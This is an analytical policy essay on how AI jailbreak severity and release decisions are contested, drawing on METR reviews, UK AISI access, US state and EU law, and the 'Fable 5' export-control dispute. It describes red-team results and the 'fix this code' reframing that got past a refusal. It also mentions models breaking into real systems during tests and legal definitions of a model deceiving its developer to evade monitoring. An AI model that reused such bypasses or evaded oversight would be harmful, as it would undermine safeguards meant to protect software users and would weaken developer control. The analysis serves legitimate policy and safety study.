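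The reasons for agreeing with a rating also affect how long it remains valid. A low rating based on good safeguards may still hold for a somewhat stronger model, but a rating based on limited capabilities needs checking each time the model improves. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

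Earlier reviews had found more basic problems. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about the use of the model, but its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned about the model since its release.

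In March, METR (2026) reviewed a different report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks. This review has the same weakness for release decisions, because developers don't have evidence from public use before launch and can only gather it by exposing customers to the risk.

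A company sometimes discovers a problem just by preparing its records for outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. While preparing material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

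### Britain loses and regains early access

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying this was the first time a major model had reached the market without the institute seeing it beforehand. Comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried officials in the British government and at UK AISI, and that some feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

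Three weeks later, on September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI as well as Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. UK AISI could still test a public model as any customer could, but it would have had no chance to find flaws before the launch and no guarantee of seeing a version without safeguards.

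A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions. The official's account could explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. UK AISI had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its July launch, so if the policy did apply to every new model, it must have put the US first without making Britain wait until after the release.

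The request lasted 17 days. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day and said the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

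His caution seems right. Britain regained its access through lobbying, and it has no more legal power over the companies than it had in August. UK AISI can lose access if a developer changes its mind or a foreign government pressures the developer.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. METR asks for donations, and said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). Contracted testers get their fees from the developer whose model they attack, so they have a financial reason not to annoy it. On funding alone, the government testers and METR look much more independent than the contractors.

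Social ties can put pressure on testers as well as money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if its employees who deal with the company had to be as independent as financial auditors.

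The criticism of METR's social ties is fair, but METR's published work is some evidence that it isn't captured. METR reported the survey error and called the August report inadequate, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but that doesn't prove bias, since Anthropic may have been right.

Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, is harder to answer. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank can't end its supervision because it dislikes the findings. UK AISI's experience in September suggests that even government testers can have their access revoked.

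Control over publication has loosened somewhat. For the October 20 review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of its method, not its conclusions. Under new terms announced on October 15, six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

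Anthropic can still remove confidential information, however. The following month, it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, and METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

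Redactions matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR said much of this evidence was. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider has no good way to settle whether they had, because most of the key evidence is hidden.

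## What the law says about who may block a release

No law gives UK AISI or METR the power to stop a launch. To overrule a developer, a public authority would need some combination of five powers: to define severity, demand the evidence, test the model, delay or withdraw it, and punish a wrong rating. No US body has all five under the rules compared here, and the European Commission comes closest to having them.

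The table's first two rows cover an executive order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 and a voluntary accord six companies signed that September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency. The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| | Define severity | Demand evidence | Test the model | Delay or withdraw it | Punish a wrong rating |
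|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Only which models count as highly capable at hacking | No | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| September accord | No | No | Only an auditor the company hires | No | No |
| FTC | No | Yes | No | Through a settlement or a legal case | If a public claim was deceptive |
| State laws | Only which harms and incidents count | Set reports only | No, though Illinois requires a private audit from 2028 | No | For some misleading statements |
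| EU AI Act | Broad kinds of risk; developers set their own acceptance criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | For breaching a duty, but not for an honest mistake alone |

### The federal order of June 2

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than developers, the power to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure this with classified tests and share the results with developers "as appropriate". The label describes a model's abilities, so it doesn't determine how severe a particular jailbreak is. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at helping people make a pathogen would not qualify.

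The label doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned early release to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft of the order had allowed 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases.

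Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that the government used against Fable 5 later that month.

Section 2(d) tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms that they are real and prioritises repairs. This involves judging the severity of vulnerabilities in the software under attack, rather than flaws in the AI model. If a jailbroken model found a vulnerability in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help get it patched, but it has no stated role in deciding whether the model's developer must fix the jailbreak.

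Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on August 3 that it was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

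A developer could train a model to do well or badly on the test questions, which is a good reason to keep them secret. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, including what happens if officials think a flaw is serious and the developer disagrees.

### The September accord

The accord of September 29 deals with how companies supervise themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

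1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from everybody involved and makes sure that the company fixes identified problems.

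The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

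The fourth layer could matter most in a dispute about severity. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic may otherwise hear of a release decision only after launch. Under the accord, an auditor who thinks management has underrated a flaw can go to the directors. They still work within the company, though, and the accord sets no severity level at which they must act.

Trump called the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, and Congress is at an impasse over legislation, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

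### The FTC and claims about safety

The accord could acquire some legal force through the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A company that advertises a safety commitment and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

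The subpoenas are not findings of wrongdoing, but they let investigators compare what a company's staff wrote about a flaw with what the company told the public, which most outside testers cannot do. The two can differ a good deal. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised cybersecurity concerns that went unheeded. Months later, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

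Under the FTC's usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. If a developer announces that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools, but nobody at the company ran the comparison, the claim is legally risky even if it is true. A developer that announces no rating takes less risk, although leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The law may therefore make developers more careful about severity claims and less willing to publish them.

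The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, then seek fines if the company breaks it. Such an order can bar a company from using a system. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years earlier, so these orders are a poor way to prevent a bad release.

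### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two state laws take effect a year later. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

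SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

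The first three require actual harm, and the fourth covers deception by the model. A severe jailbreak that a tester finds before launch is therefore not a reportable incident and doesn't start the deadlines below.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
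| Duty to have an outside audit | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's reporting channel will also be open to the public, as IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explains. A report there must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so an outside researcher with only a jailbreak would struggle to complete it.

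SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write an attack and then directs the attack personally, the risk may fall outside the definition, even if the damage is enormous. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale mainly covers this kind of misuse, so a jailbreak could be rated CJS-4 and still pose no catastrophic risk under California law.

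The opposite mismatch is also possible. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. So a developer can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. If Anthropic's approach were extended to biology, a rival's chatbot could count toward the baseline and reduce the rating to zero.

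The three laws require disclosure, but none lets the state overrule a developer's judgement before release. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must provide summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve these documents.

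New York came closest to going further. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes and signed the final version, which omits the ban, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law also has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, but it probably could not use them to give itself a veto over releases, because it administers a disclosure law.

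Illinois's main addition to what the other two laws require is an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. This gives the public more than the accord does, since the companies' December commitments, as Stan lists them, don't include publishing audit findings.

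The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. If the framework allows a release whenever monitoring is good enough, the auditor can question whether the monitoring meets that standard but may not be able to object to the standard itself. An annual audit may also examine a particular flaw only long after the launch.

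Illinois must designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance that impose requirements equivalent to or stricter than its own, and complying with those can satisfy the corresponding state duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord probably doesn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

A wrong severity rating doesn't by itself break these laws. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The fines are also small for the largest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

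### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives a public authority much stronger powers. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by red-teaming, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

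These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them against model developers until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance leaves much of that judgement to them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs it must define and justify its own risk acceptance criteria, including a safety margin. The company then compares the model with those criteria and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

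The code limits this discretion. Every signatory has to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators don't decide whether the company may release the model.

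The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and four articles of the Act give the Commission most of the powers that American authorities lack:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code.
- Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.
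- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request made under Article 93. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model, which makes it harder to defend a low rating by hiding the evidence.

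The AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, and signatories don't have to give the AI Office their full report on its risks until they put it on the market. The Commission can act on its own view of the risk, but it will often form that view after the launch. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap for products that manufacturers certify themselves.

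Incident reports come later still. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which a system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code sets reporting deadlines from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. As in the American states, a jailbreak found by a tester doesn't count if nobody has used it to do harm.

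### A disagreement one week before launch

Suppose a tester reports the homework trick, which gets a model to write a working attack on hospital booking software in 3 of 20 attempts.

The developer rates the flaw low because most attempts fail and its monitoring should catch anyone who keeps trying. The tester rates it high because someone who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. The launch is a week away, in February 2027, when all of these rules except the Illinois audit are in force. The developer has signed both the accord and the EU code.

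Under the June order, a government tester can ask for a delay, but the developer doesn't have to agree. The clearinghouse might reduce the danger by getting the booking software patched. Hospitals that installed the patch would be safe from this attack, but the trick might still produce attacks on other software.

Under the accord, the company makes the final decision, though its board might overrule the managers who chose the low rating. If the tester is the company's outside auditor, the finding can go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes identified problems. The directors could insist on a delay or accept management's view that monitoring solves the problem. If they accept that view, the auditor has no further appeal under the accord.

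The FTC would be very unlikely to finish an investigation within a week, so the developer can launch. But if the developer tells customers that outside testing found no serious weaknesses, the tester's written report is evidence that the claim was misleading. The FTC would only have to decide whether the developer had a reasonable basis for the claim, not which severity rating was right.

The developer's decision to release also stands in California, New York and Illinois. The developer must publish the required reports, but it has no incident to report because nobody has been harmed. The flaw may not count towards catastrophic risk, because a human would be directing the attack. If the developer had privately concluded that the flaw did count, but published a summary saying the opposite, the state attorney general could seek a fine.

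In the EU, the developer can release the model over the tester's objection if it finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria. If it finds the risk unacceptable, the code forbids the release. The tester can alert the AI Office, which may demand the test results and evaluate the model. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also send a formal alert if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, but this would almost certainly take longer than a week. Until then, people in the EU could use the model, and the homework trick would still work.

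## The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government forced it offline over a jailbreak, although no American AI law gave any authority the power to block a model. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies send abroad. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but officials considered it dangerous. Hardly anyone outside the two sides had read the report they were arguing about, and many of the public claims come from unnamed sources with a stake in the dispute.

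### What testers had found before the launch

Fable 5's underlying model is very good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, the new model succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to keep that extra ability from the public. When the classifiers flagged a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

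At the launch on June 9, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of the attempts, however, were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The system card gives these results:

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
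| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox attack, after five days adapting an earlier method; none universal |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; parts of longer attacks after about two more days |

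Bounty participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Given 2,000 failures, the rule of three implies that probably fewer than about 0.15% of similar attempts would work, but UK AISI's experts attacked in a different way.

UK AISI called its results interim. On launch day it was still modifying its attack to try to get it to complete long tasks, and it cautioned that the time it had taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Anthropic disclosed this progress towards a universal jailbreak and released the model anyway. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It planned to catch and block successful techniques after launch, and to help with this it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

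Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* recounts that officials later complained that Anthropic had not waited for the voluntary testing arrangements in the June 2 executive order. Those arrangements did not yet exist at launch, and the order didn't require Anthropic to wait for them.

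### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reasons for running the tests are unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

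An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10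 p.m.

Export controls are an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak because they restrict who may use the model without changing its safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak.

### Whether the government had the power

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One regulates military-intelligence uses by users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The order went much further, covering a French hospital as well as a Russian spy agency, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential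 to national security.

Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

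Commerce's best reply is probably that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. If sharing the program isn't a controlled release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why distillation should make every chatbot answer one.

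Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about its use of the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), and on June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government.

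### "Fix this code"

The fullest outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She was criticising the Commerce Department, and she sits on one of its technical advisory committees.

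In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes what the researchers did:

1. They collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and wrote new code with vulnerabilities planted in it.
2. They told three models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) to check the code for security problems, and Fable 5 declined.
3. They asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied.
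4. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Defence and attack overlap in the last step. To check that a repair works, a programmer usually runs a script that tries to trigger the original bug. An attacker can run the same script against a computer without the repair to learn how to exploit the bug. Moussouris can therefore describe the output as tests for patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

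Moussouris argues that this was "not a guardrail bypass" because defenders need to make such requests every day. But the researchers did get past a safeguard, since Fable 5 refused one request and then met another that revealed much the same information. Anthropic also calls the technique a bypass, though it says the technique reached only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. In Fortune's (2026) summary, Moussouris thinks the jailbreak was easy but Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk. This argument is stronger, but it is about whether to accept the risk, and someone could agree with it and still rate the flaw as fairly severe.

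Her account also complicates Anthropic's first description of the evidence. On June 12, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The planted bugs were better evidence that the technique could find new vulnerabilities, because a model may recognise known ones from its training data but can't have memorised bugs that researchers had just planted. However, the researchers may have planted easy ones.

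More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. One secondary report described the letter as supporting the controls, but Moussouris, who signed it, confirms that it opposed them. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and that the controls deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese models were only months behind. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is good evidence of how useful the models were to defenders, but little evidence of how dangerous this particular technique was.

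### Whether the bypass was dangerous

As its main evidence, Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It didn't say how many attempts each model needed, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5 was faster or more reliable.

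The officials' accounts are more alarming, but they differ greatly on how much access the workaround gave. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that it opened the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Axios' sources described access to "portions" of Mythos, and Quartz (2026) reported that the researchers had partially bypassed the safeguards. Officials published no test results that would show which account was right.

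David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said it was hard to call a bypass anything other than serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). On this view, the modest results in Amazon's report didn't matter much, because the researchers had got through the barrier that separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and somebody else might do more with the same access. This is a reasonable concern about an unfamiliar jailbreak, but Sacks's conclusion depends on how far the technique reached, because a narrow jailbreak wouldn't open everything behind that barrier.

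Semafor's sources, whom Nolan cites, said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their discussions of the jailbreak. Proof of active use would have been a good reason to treat the flaw as urgent, but none became public.

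At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to. He did not say how severe the government had judged the jailbreak to be.

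### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who described the company's first response as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Another told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

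The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was available. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The Anthropic source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can refuse to withdraw a model within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic wouldn't withdraw the model immediately, but it doesn't establish that the company refused to repair it. The repair took about two weeks, so withdrawal was probably the only quick remedy on June 12.

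Amodei answered the request by arguing that the flaw was minor. Fortune reports that company representatives told officials other models could easily achieve the same result, but didn't persuade them. Officials felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough, according to Politico's account in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Even if Anthropic's severity rating was correct, it didn't settle whether the company should pause access while the government checked. A pause of a few days might have avoided a shutdown of more than two weeks, but it would have inconvenienced customers and let officials take a model offline without first showing that anything was wrong with it.

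The Decoder suggested that the government might be demanding "unhackable" models, though it quotes no official making that demand and bases the inference partly on an official's complaint that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen. Sacks asked only for a fix to this particular jailbreak, and the government eventually accepted an imperfect fix. No developer can currently make an unhackable model, and Anthropic warned that applying a rule against narrow jailbreaks across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

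### The finding under Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale appeared in July, too late for the dispute, but its rules show where the two sides differed. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the rating starts from the sum of the jailbreak's scores on all four axes.

Each axis in the table is assumed to run from 0 to 4. Ease scores 3 because the prompt is only three words long, but the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability scores 4 because almost anybody might think of typing "fix this code". The other scores follow from each side's account.

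| Assumption | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is right that other models do the same | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |
| Officials are right that it opens Mythos's full abilities | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 out of 16 |
| The gain is as large as officials believe, but the technique is narrow | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 out of 16 |
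| The technique is broad, but other models do the same | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

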